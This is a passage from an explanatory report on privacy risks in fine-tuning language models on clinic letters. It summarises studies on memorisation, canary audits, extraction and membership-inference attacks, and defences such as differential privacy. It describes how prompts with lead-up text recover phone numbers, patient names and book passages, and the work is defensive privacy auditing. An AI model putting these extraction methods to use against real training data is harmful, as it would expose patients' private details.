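Memorisation means that the weights retain something specific to a training record. Extraction means recovering it through the model's answers. A successful extraction proves memorisation, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker used the wrong prompt. Membership means that a record was in the training set, which can be sensitive even if nobody recovers any of its text. If the network trained a model only on letters from an HIV clinic, showing that a patient's letter was among them would reveal the diagnosis.

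A model can also get a private fact right without having memorised it. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the coded hospital records of 228,508 patients and tried to make it reveal diagnoses of depression. They prompted it with just enough of each patient's history to match no other patient in the training data. The model generated the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for patients with depression in the training data and 16.8% for patients with depression it had never seen, so it was guessing the diagnosis rather than recalling it.

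### Canaries and four measurements

To rule out guessing by the model, researchers add canaries to the training data, which are test records containing a known secret. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes the method and its use on Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests words as people write emails. The secret is ideally random. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) points out that a model cannot infer a random secret from the rest of the data, so recovering it is evidence of memorisation.

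The loss gap, one of four common measurements, compares the model's loss on canaries that were in the training data, $M$, with its loss on similar ones that the researchers left out, $R$. The loss $\ell(z)$ is lower when the text $z$ is more predictable to the model.

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}_{z\in R}[\ell(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\in M}[\ell(z)]$$

A gap near zero gives no sign of memorisation. If the loss is averaged per token, as it usually is, a gap of 0.36 means that the model gives tokens in a seen canary about 1.4 times the probability, on average, that it gives tokens in an unseen one.

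Exposure ranks the true secret among a set of possible secrets $\mathcal{Y}$ by the probability the model gives each of them. If the true one has rank $r$,

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|-\log_2 r.$$

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. A code ranked first among them has an exposure of 13.3, and one ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.6. A code that the model has never seen would typically rank around 5,000th, with an exposure of about 1.

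Membership-inference AUC measures how well a test distinguishes records the model was trained on from records it wasn't. It is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The extraction rate is the simplest of the four. For canaries that appear $f$ times in the training data,

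$$E(f)=\frac{\text{canaries recovered}}{\text{canaries tested}}.$$

Only the extraction rate directly measures whether someone can get the secret out of the model. The other measurements usually need the model's probabilities, which the network can compute because it has the weights.

### How repetition affects extraction

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used all four measurements on the same models. They added 800 canaries to 75,000 ordinary training examples. Each canary consisted of an email address or phone number and the text leading up to it. Two hundred of the canaries appeared once, and smaller groups appeared 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The researchers kept another 1,000 canaries out of the training data for comparison.

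The team fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with LoRA, in three ways. Plain training had no protection. Clipped training limited how far any one example could push the weights in a single step. Private training also added random noise, with an epsilon of 5. The team ran each combination three times, then gave the models the lead-up text and checked whether the greedy answer contained the secret. After plain training, they recovered these percentages of the canaries:

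| Model | 1 appearance | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |

In two models, the team recovered more than half of the canaries that appeared 10 times in the training data. Training went over the data three times, so the models processed each of those canaries 30 times. The columns contain different canaries, which could have distorted comparisons between them, so the team also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 canaries at different repetition counts. Recovery rose from none at 1 appearance to 36% at 5 and 90% at 10.

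The much lower leak rates for Gemma 3 and VaultGemma in the table are not a good reason to choose either model. All four models in that comparison used the same learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues gave each model the settings that produced the best results on its tasks, and all four leaked between 69% and 96% of the canaries that appeared ten times. Gemma 3's rate rose from 1.1% to 93.6%. VaultGemma's reached 95.8% even though Google had pretrained it with differential privacy, so protecting the pretraining data did not protect what developers added later. A clinic that adjusts its settings until the letters read well is probably closer to the second set of runs.

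Clipping did not reliably lower the rate. It cut Llama's rate at ten appearances from 64.4% to 2.2%, but at fifty appearances the rate was still 100%. For Gemma 3 at fifty appearances, clipping raised the rate from 61.7% to 83.3%.

Private training worked far better. None of the 9,600 attempts against the privately trained models recovered a secret, and neither did sampling ten answers for each canary. Noor and colleagues warn that this does not prove extraction impossible. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker for a secret that appears fifty times in the training data than for one that appears once.

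Accuracy fell as a result. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Plain, same settings | Private, same settings | Plain, tuned settings | Private, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% | 79.5% | 47.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% | 87.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 58.0% | 80.6% | 72.4% |
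| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 32.4% | 59.9% | 36.7% |

Tuning recovered a good part of the loss for the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, and the tuned private models still leaked nothing in the tests. Tuning did not help Llama. The network can't tell from these figures how private training would affect an 8-billion-parameter model that writes letters, but it should expect to spend time tuning the settings.

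Noor and colleagues also checked whether the statistical scores could identify which canaries would leak. In the tuned runs, a membership test separated seen canaries from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96 for three of the four models. When the team used the same kind of test to predict which seen canaries they could extract, the AUC was 0.54. Using the loss instead gave an AUC of 0.69. The network therefore can't use membership scores to find the patients most at risk and has to attempt the extraction instead.

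### Phone numbers in the Enron emails

A model may leak a detail that appeared only once in its fine-tuning data. Al Sahili and colleagues used LoRA, as many companies would, to fine-tune two models on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose staff emails became public. The data combined 2,000 emails containing phone numbers with 14,500 others. Given the text before a phone number that appeared once, Llama 3.2 1B completed the number correctly 33.5% of the time and Qwen2.5 1.5B did so 44.8% of the time. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

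Noor and colleagues used the same Llama model and recovered nothing that appeared only once in the training data. Different training settings could explain much of the gap, since Gemma 3 leaked about 30% of the canaries that appeared once after tuning. But the Enron emails are also a less controlled test. They have been public for years, so some of the numbers may have been in the base models' pretraining data, and the reported results don't include how many numbers the models could complete before fine-tuning. A number in someone's signature may also have appeared in several of the background emails. Records that appear only once in a training set can still leak, but one in three is probably too high an estimate of the leak rate for records that have never left a hospital.

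### Details that the model can copy

The other contents of a training example can affect memorization more than repetition does. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions. Each canary had an invented customer and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. When the question also contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code instead of remembering it. When the researchers blacked out the code in the question, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

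The Erlangen model probably learned its department head's name in the same way. In the clinic network's data, a date of birth that appears in both the doctor's notes and the letter is probably much safer than one that appears only in the letter. The clinic network should therefore look for details that are in its old letters but not in the notes, such as those that office software inserted into the letterhead.

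In a third arrangement, the private detail appears only in the notes. Even when training computes no loss on the notes, they still affect the weight updates. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues studied this in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), using 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich university hospital. They trained models to write follow-up plans, which did not require patients' names, and then tried to get the models to produce names from the summaries. Their stronger attack gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter.

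Averaged over several runs, Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 46 afterwards. The number of different names barely changed, from 15 to 14, so the fine-tuned model mostly produced the same few names more often. Without the first letter as a hint, the attack recovered about one name. On 2,553 pathology reports, greedy decoding recovered none. Szep and colleagues also counted every generated name that occurred anywhere in the summaries, which gave totals in the thousands. These totals overstate the evidence for memorisation, since the model's total was almost as high before fine-tuning, presumably because many patients have common German names.

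How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the attack produced it. Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce the secret as their answer, while the Munich models never had to write a name during training. This difference may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

Szep and colleagues compared four remedies. The table gives averages over several runs for three of them. The quality score measures how closely the follow-up plans matched the real ones, with 1 as the maximum.

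| Remedy | How it works | Names recovered | Different names | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46 | 14 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy | Adds noise during training | 27 | 13 | 0.701 |
| Unlearning | Makes chosen names less likely after training | 29 | 14 | 0.700 |
| Preference training | Rewards text with the names masked, after training | 31 | 13 | 0.721 |

The remaining remedy, regularisation, discouraged the model from predicting chosen names while it was still learning the task. Instead, it made names easier to recover. In one run, the attack recovered 6,841 names, compared with 91 from a model trained without any remedy.

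The best remedy cut the number of recovered names by about 40%, but runs without a remedy differed so much that chance could account for some of the reduction. The ranking of remedies also changed with model size. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the size the network plans to use, preference training reduced the count from 48 to 3, while with differential privacy it was 50. That was a single run, and the quality score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. The network could try preference training, but it would have to test the result on its own letters.

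### Training on generated text

Some developers try to avoid the problem by training on text written by another model, but this text can also contain real people's details. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) gave a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the openings of about 2,200 Enron emails and had it write the rest. They fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the results and prompted them for the email addresses of 1,000 people. All these models had been pretrained on data that included Enron emails. After fine-tuning, the number of addresses recovered from the three models rose from 36 to 52, from 41 to 53 and from 48 to 58.

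Akkus and colleagues conclude that generated data can make a model more likely to reveal what it learned in pretraining. Their evidence is mixed. They counted near matches as successes and reported the most successful attack for each model. The attacks also succeeded more often against a model that had never trained on Enron emails, so part of the increase probably came from learning how companies form addresses, such as an initial followed by a surname. According to the paper, both the email openings and the 1,000 test cases came from the first rows of the same dataset, so some real text may have entered the fine-tuning set directly.

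The generated emails are the clearer warning because they contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, including addresses at Enron's domain. If the network used a model trained on real letters to write artificial ones, it would have to check the output against its patient records before calling it anonymous.

### What the downloaded model already remembers

The weights the network downloads also contain memorised text that the network never chose. The best measurements come from books, because researchers can get the originals. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). About every ten characters through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this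 probability was at least 0.1%. This is a strict standard, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reach only 0.5% for the whole passage.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages on average, but the rate varied widely between books. It had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given the first few words and some help at the chapter breaks, it generated an almost exact copy of the entire Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same training data, less than 0.4% was extractable from any of the models. As a check, Cooper and colleagues tested books published after the Llama models' training and could extract only copyright notices and popular quotations.

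A model can retain personal details in the same way. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested 500 documents from Pythia's pretraining data that each contained an email address or phone number. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was given the text before the detail and generated 32 continuations. For 83 documents (16.6%), at least one continuation contained the exact address or number, which the model did not produce after an unrelated text. The rate was 35.8% for code and similar files and 12.1% for ordinary prose. Membership tests based on the same kind of sampling added almost nothing to what a program could learn from the documents' words alone, so a developer who looked only at the average membership score would have missed all 83 documents.

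These results do not give a leakage rate for the network's model. Larger models memorise more, and Llama 3.1 8B had memorised far less of the books than the 70-billion-parameter version. Someone would also need the right lead-up text to find a particular person's details. But if the finished model writes a stranger's phone number, the number may have come from the provider's data, in which case handling the letters more carefully would not have prevented the leak.

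### Preparing the letters

The network's most reliable protection is to keep details out of the training set. It can start by removing everything the model doesn't need to write a good letter. Names, addresses, dates of birth and patient numbers can come from the patient database after the model has written the letter.

The next step is to limit how much any one patient contributes to the training data. Ordinary deduplication removes only identical documents, so it would keep all fifty letters about one patient if each were slightly different. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much such near-copies matter. A copy with 10% of its tokens changed contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens changed still contributed 13% to 19%. If fifty letters share a medical history that differs by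 about 10% each time, the model could memorise it about as well as from 30 exact copies.

The network should therefore group the letters by patient and keep, say, five from each, choosing ones with little text in common. The forty patients with fifty letters each would then supply 200 letters instead of 2,000. This removes less than 5% of the training set, and most of the removed text is repetition.

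It can then replace the identifiers that remain in the text with invented ones of the same kind, using a different name in each letter so that no name recurs across letters. The software that finds identifiers will miss some. If each letter has ten and the software catches 99%, about 4,000 will remain in 40,000 letters. Replacing names also doesn't make an unusual medical history anonymous. Stibbe and colleagues note that a combination of medical events can single out a patient, and in a small town a rare diagnosis and the month of an operation might be enough.

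The network should also ask whether the model needs to learn from old letters. With retrieval, the letters stay in a database. When a doctor starts a new letter about a patient, the software checks the doctor's permissions, then gives the model only the relevant letters about that patient. A fine-tuned model can't restrict access this way, because everyone uses the same weights. With retrieval, the network can also correct or delete a letter without retraining the model.

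Retrieval suits facts about individual patients, while fine-tuning is better for teaching a consistent style. If the network needs only the style, a smaller set of carefully cleaned letters may be enough. But if someone sets the retrieval permissions wrongly, the software can show a complete letter to the wrong person, even without an extraction attack.

### A canary audit for the clinic network

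If the network does fine-tune, it can test its own model before using it.

1. It invents 200 patients with four letters each, like a typical real patient. Each has a random phone number that appears in all four letters but not in the doctor's notes, since this arrangement makes memorisation most likely.
2. It invents another 200 patients in the same way and keeps them out of the training set.
3. It spreads the 800 canary letters evenly among the real ones, where they make up about 2% of the total, and trains the model with the settings it intends to use.
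4. It gives the model the text before each phone number, once with greedy decoding and 32 times with sampling. It counts a number as recovered if any answer contains it. It also computes the exposure, which can reveal memorisation too weak for extraction.
5. It repeats the test on the patients it left out. If it recovers any of their numbers, the test itself is faulty.
6. It trains a throwaway model on the canary letters alone, many times over, and checks that the test recovers the numbers from that model.

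Without the last step, the network couldn't tell whether the model was safe or the test was broken. Stibbe and colleagues included such a check in their audit. They assigned each patient a random label, A or B, and tested how well the model could recover it. For the full model, the AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for those left out, a faint but real sign of memorisation. For a model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, the AUC for those patients was 1.000. The labelled model was trained separately from the main one, so the result was only indirect evidence about the main model. The network's canaries describe people who don't exist, so it can avoid this problem by putting the audited model into service.

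Suppose the network recovers none of the 200 numbers. If each canary had the same independent chance $p$ of leaking, the probability of seeing no leaks would be $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leakage rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 1.5\%.$$

The 200 canaries are not a random sample of the network's 10,000 patients, so we cannot conclude from the bound that at most 150 patients are at risk. Every canary has four letters and one secret in a fixed place, so the audit included nobody like the forty patients with fifty letters. If all forty were fully recoverable, they would still be only 0.4% of patients, which is well below the bound. Even a random sample of 200 real patients would miss all forty about 45% of the time.

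The result also depends on the design of the canaries. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B with canaries that each appeared four times and measured a median exposure of 3.4. When they added more heavily repeated canaries to the same training run, the canaries that appeared four times reached the maximum of 13.3. Canaries near the end of training were the most exposed when the learning rate was constant, but the least exposed when it fell during training. Such effects act on many canaries at once, so the 200 results are not fully independent, although the formula assumes they are. The bound also covers only the prompts that the network tried, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

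The 1.5% limit therefore applies only to canaries of this kind, in this training run, against this attack. To learn about patients with fifty letters, the network has to test canaries that also have fifty, preferably in a separate run so that they don't affect the other canaries. If it has already capped every patient at five letters, it can skip that run and give each canary five letters.

A recovered canary proves that the model can leak a detail about someone with only four letters in the training data, so the network should not deploy that model. The network could remove more details from the letters or train on them fewer times, then repeat the audit. If canaries still leak, it can either use private training or keep the letters in the database and not train on them.

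## Training with a mathematical limit on leakage

The canary audit covers only the attacks that the clinic network tries. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can influence the finished model, and the limit holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy requires adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model worse.

### The definition

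Suppose the network could train its model twice, once on all 40,000 letters and once with a single letter left out. Training involves chance, so each set of letters could produce many different models, some more likely than others. Call the two sets $D$ and $D'$, the training procedure $\mathcal{M}$, and any group of possible models $S$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of sets, in either order, and for every $S$,

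$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Anything someone observes about the model is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely when the model is trained with the letter as when it is trained without it. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

A formula given by Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, turns this into a limit on guessing a secret. If an attacker would guess it with probability $p$ without the model, then with the model

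$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}]\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/p}+\delta.$$

The table leaves out delta and applies these limits to two cases. In one, someone initially sees a 1% chance that a particular letter was in the training set. In the other, an attacker has one guess at a random seven-digit phone number that appears in one letter.

| Epsilon | Largest ratio, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | A 1% suspicion can rise to | Limit on guessing the number |
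|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 20 | 485 million | almost 100% | 98% |

These are upper limits, and real attackers usually succeed far less often. Still, an epsilon of 5 gives strong protection to a random phone number but almost none to an easily guessed fact. If half of a clinic's patients have a diagnosis, the limit on an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular patient has it is 99.3%. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, 2026) proves that, in general, differential privacy controls extraction only when the attacker's chance of guessing the secret beforehand is below a threshold.

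Differential privacy also lets the model learn patterns shared by many letters. If the letters show that most patients on a certain drug have a certain disease, someone who knows that a patient takes the drug can infer the disease, whether or not that patient's letter was in the training set. Liu, Evans and Xiong add that a private model can still reproduce text that would have been likely anyway, such as a passage from a famous book. The guarantee limits how much training on a record raises a text's probability, which may already have been high.

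Two properties make the guarantee practical. First, nothing anyone does to the finished model, such as compressing it or asking it a million questions, can weaken the guarantee unless they use the letters again. Second, if the network does use the letters again, the combined epsilon is at most the sum of the separate epsilons. Two models trained on the same letters with an epsilon of 5 each have a combined epsilon of at most 10.

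### DP-SGD, step by step

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the change to the weights that would reduce the loss fastest) and moves the weights a little in that direction. DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, changes these steps. For the network, it might work as follows.

1. The program picks letters at random, giving each a 1 in 80 chance of selection. The average batch has 500 letters.
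2. It computes a separate gradient for each letter.
3. It clips any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$. If $C$ is 1, it divides a gradient of length 8 by 8 and leaves one of length 0.6 alone. An unusual letter can then pull the weights no harder than an ordinary one.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size $B$.
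5. It updates the weights with the result.
6. It records the privacy spent and stops before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon.

With $g_i$ as the gradient for letter $i$ and $\sigma$ as the noise multiplier, steps 3 and 4 produce

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

Three passes through the letters would take about 240 steps. Adding up a separate epsilon for each step would give a needlessly high total, so the software uses a more exact calculation that accounts for the random selection and the shape of the noise. Usually the developer chooses epsilon, delta, the batch size and the number of steps, and a library such as Meta's Opacus calculates how much noise to add.

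*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) explains that a low clipping length or a lot of noise protects records better but can stop the model from learning. It also explains that large batches reduce the effect of the noise, but each record is then used in more training steps, which uses up the privacy budget faster.

The noise also grows with the number of trained weights. Across $d$ weights, its typical length is $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$, while each letter's gradient is at most $C$ long however many weights there are. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix described earlier, the typical noise length is $4{,}096\,\sigma C$ with full fine-tuning and $512\,\sigma C$, an eighth as much, with LoRA at a rank of 32.

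All this happens between computing a gradient and changing the weights, so the developer needs the weights and control over the training program. Closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini don't offer this kind of private training, according to *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). Even if a provider did offer it, the developer would have to trust the provider to add the noise. A developer that trains on its own machines can check the program. The guarantee holds for any starting weights, even if someone has altered the base model to make it leak fine-tuning data.

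### One letter or one patient

The definition compares two datasets that differ by one record, and most software treats each training example as a record. With the default settings, the network would get a guarantee for each letter separately, but its patients presumably care about everything the network has written about them.

For a patient with $k$ letters, the general rule multiplies epsilon by $k$. With four letters, an epsilon of 5 per letter becomes 20 per patient, and the largest ratio rises from about 148 to about 485 million. Delta grows as well:

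$$\varepsilon_k=k\varepsilon,\qquad \delta_k=\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

Here the rule multiplies delta by about 3.3 million, so a common choice of $10^{-5}$ per letter would become 33 per patient. Because no probability exceeds 1, a delta of 33 gives the patient no guarantee under this rule. To get $10^{-5}$ per patient, the network would need a delta of about $3\times10^{-12}$ per letter, and the ratio would still be 485 million.

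The rule applies to any private procedure, so it is looser than necessary for DP-SGD, for which researchers have found tighter calculations. Che also shows that, when delta is zero and there are two or more copies, multiplying epsilon by the number of copies always gives a higher limit on memorisation than the exact one, which can still be weak.

Experimental results look much more reassuring than these formulas. Noor and colleagues recovered no secrets at an epsilon of 5, even when a secret appeared fifty times. Under the general rule, fifty appearances raise that epsilon to 250 and give a ratio with 109 digits. The researchers also recovered none at epsilons of 3 and 8, with secrets that appeared 1, 10 and 50 times.

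The gap exists because the formula has to hold for the worst possible data and for an attacker who already knows every other letter, while the experiment tried one greedy answer and, at an epsilon of 5, ten sampled answers per secret. The formula probably overstates the danger to a patient with fifty letters, and the experiment may well understate it. The network can cite the experiment as encouraging evidence, but it can't promise patients more protection than the mathematics supports.

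### Protecting the whole patient

The remedy is to define neighbouring datasets as ones that differ by all of one patient's letters. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to do this. The simpler one caps the number of records per person and adds enough noise to mask that many records. The other, user-wise DP-SGD, samples people instead of records at each training step, averages the gradients of several records from each selected person, and clips that average, so a patient with fifty letters can have no more influence on any step than a patient with one.

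In their main test, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 125-million-parameter model, on 240,173 Enron emails and measured its perplexity, where lower is better. Half of the senders had written two emails or fewer, but one had written 5,049, so a guarantee per email would have protected some senders much less than others.

| Epsilon per sender | Capped emails | User-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
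| 1 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 28.3 |

User-wise training without noise reached 18.6. On book summaries, where each book counted as a person, noise did much less harm, raising the figure from about 24.1 to 27.0 at an epsilon of 8. The user-wise method was usually slightly better, but the capped method is easier to add to existing software. A higher cap adds more varied text but also requires more noise. A cap of five emails per sender worked better than ten at an epsilon of 1, while ten worked better at an epsilon of 8.

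The main drawback of patient-level privacy for the network is that it would have fewer units to average over, because it has 40,000 letters but only 10,000 patients. With the same 1 in 80 chance of selection, the average batch would contain 125 patients instead of 500 letters. The same noise would be divided by 125 instead of 500, making it four times as strong. Larger batches would dilute the noise, but each patient would then take part more often, and the software would have to add more noise to keep epsilon the same. Patient-level privacy therefore suits a national health service better than a small group of clinics.

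### Different leakage at the same epsilon

Two models with the same guarantee can leak different amounts in practice. Marek and colleagues studied this with Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data is public. They fine-tuned it on four datasets from the same sources as its pretraining data (books, computer code and emails) and on two unfamiliar ones (English chat dialogues and German Wikipedia). They ran a strong membership-inference attack and measured its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One of the fine-tuning methods, prefix tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a set of numbers that steer the model like an invisible prompt.

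| Method | Familiar data, epsilon 8 | Unfamiliar data, epsilon 8 | Familiar data, epsilon 0.1 | Unfamiliar data, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Familiar data leaked more on average, even when the base model had not seen the exact text. Passages held back from pretraining leaked as much as passages it had been trained on. LoRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest score in every column, which is a better argument for it than Marek and colleagues' conclusion that it protects unfamiliar data best. Its lead on unfamiliar data is tiny, and prefix tuning was marginally better at an epsilon of 8.

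The attacker in this test needs to train a comparison model on other records from the same dataset, so an outsider would need a supply of the network's letters. When the attacker had only the public base model for comparison, the average AUC at an epsilon of 8 was 0.55 for familiar data and 0.51 for unfamiliar data. Anyone can download an open-weight base model, so the network should expect at least this weaker attack.

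The scores at an epsilon of 0.1 are too high to take at face value. If the records inside and outside the training set are otherwise alike, and delta is negligible, the definition limits the AUC to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\approx 0.525.$$

Most scores in the table exceed this, and full fine-tuning on computer code reached 0.80. Either the two groups of records differed in some other way that the attack detected, or the training did not provide the stated guarantee. Marek and colleagues recommend epsilons below 0.1, partly because of these scores. Their general warning about an epsilon of 8 is reasonable, since the definition permits almost certain identification at that level, but small differences between methods in this table mean little.

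The network can't easily tell how closely its letters resemble the pretraining data of a model like Llama, because Meta has not published that data. Marek and colleagues left such models out of their study for this reason. With a fully open model, the network could compare its letters with the pretraining data before training. Private fine-tuning also does little to protect what the base model has already memorised. In the benchmark, most methods left nearly all of Pythia's memorised passages recoverable.

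### The cost in quality

The loss of quality varies widely between tasks. Catal and colleagues fine-tuned six code-writing models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on 1,346 Python files at epsilons of 0.1, 1 and 10. Private training greatly reduced memorisation. The models kept most of their ability to write working code, and some improved. Noor and colleagues measured much larger losses.

Private training can make a model less factually accurate without worsening its perplexity. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data was collected. They gave it the titles of some of these articles, had it write the text, and used another model to check each claim against the original. For articles on AI, the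 share of correct claims was 37.7% after ordinary training, 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at an epsilon of 8 it had apparently learned nothing about these subjects. On science articles, the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but got more facts wrong.

Human reviewers found the same pattern in the better articles, where they judged 51% of claims true after ordinary training and 43% after private training with an epsilon of 16. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability more evenly over possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. Private training did not noticeably affect facts the model had learned in pretraining.

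Part of this loss would be harmless or even welcome, because the clinic network wants the facts in a new letter to come from the doctor's notes rather than the model's memory of old letters. But a model that spreads its probabilities more evenly might also copy a dose wrongly, and the experiment did not test copying. The network should therefore have doctors mark the private model's errors on its 200 invented cases instead of relying on perplexity.

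### VaultGemma

Private fine-tuning protects only the records that the developer adds. To protect the pretraining data too, the provider has to pretrain the model with differential privacy. Google did this with VaultGemma, the 1-billion-parameter model that Noor and colleagues included in their tests. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$. Each training step used an average of about 518,000 sequences, because the noise does less harm when averaged over a very large batch.

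The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. By the general rule, a short document used seven times would have an epsilon of 14. Like a patient with fifty letters, someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages has much less protection than the headline figure suggests.

To check for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its next 50 with the original. The model produced no exact or near copies, while every earlier Gemma model had produced some. Comparisons with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019, show that limiting leakage made the model much less capable.

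| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. Ramesh and colleagues also found VaultGemma less accurate on facts than ordinary Gemma models. It would be a poor choice for the network because it is much smaller than the planned model, and fine-tuning on the letters would still have to be private. VaultGemma is more valuable as evidence that private pretraining works at this scale.

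### Newer defences

Some recent methods try to get a better model from the same guarantee by applying the noise more selectively. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses which layers of the model to train. Testing the choices on private records would weaken the guarantee, so the method first builds a substitute dataset. A commercial model writes many sample texts from a general instruction, such as a request for a film review. A program on the developer's own machine then matches each private record to the sample most like it, counts the matches for each sample, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the samples with the highest noisy counts. It uses these samples to find layers that still learn well under the worst noise of the expected strength. It then trains those layers on the private records with a method based on DP-SGD.

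At an epsilon of 5, this raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M, a small model, from 64.99% to 67.34% on four classification tasks. The gain is modest, and writing letters is a different kind of task from classification. The votes also use part of the same epsilon.

In *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the weights move in fewer directions. A short private training run shows which directions matter most. The program then projects every later gradient onto those directions and adds noise only there. If it kept 100 directions out of a million, the noise vector would be a hundredth as long. They report accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. They also suggest finding the directions with public data, which would leave the whole epsilon for the private records. Both methods protect one record at a time, so the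 network would still have to adapt them to protect all of a patient's records together.

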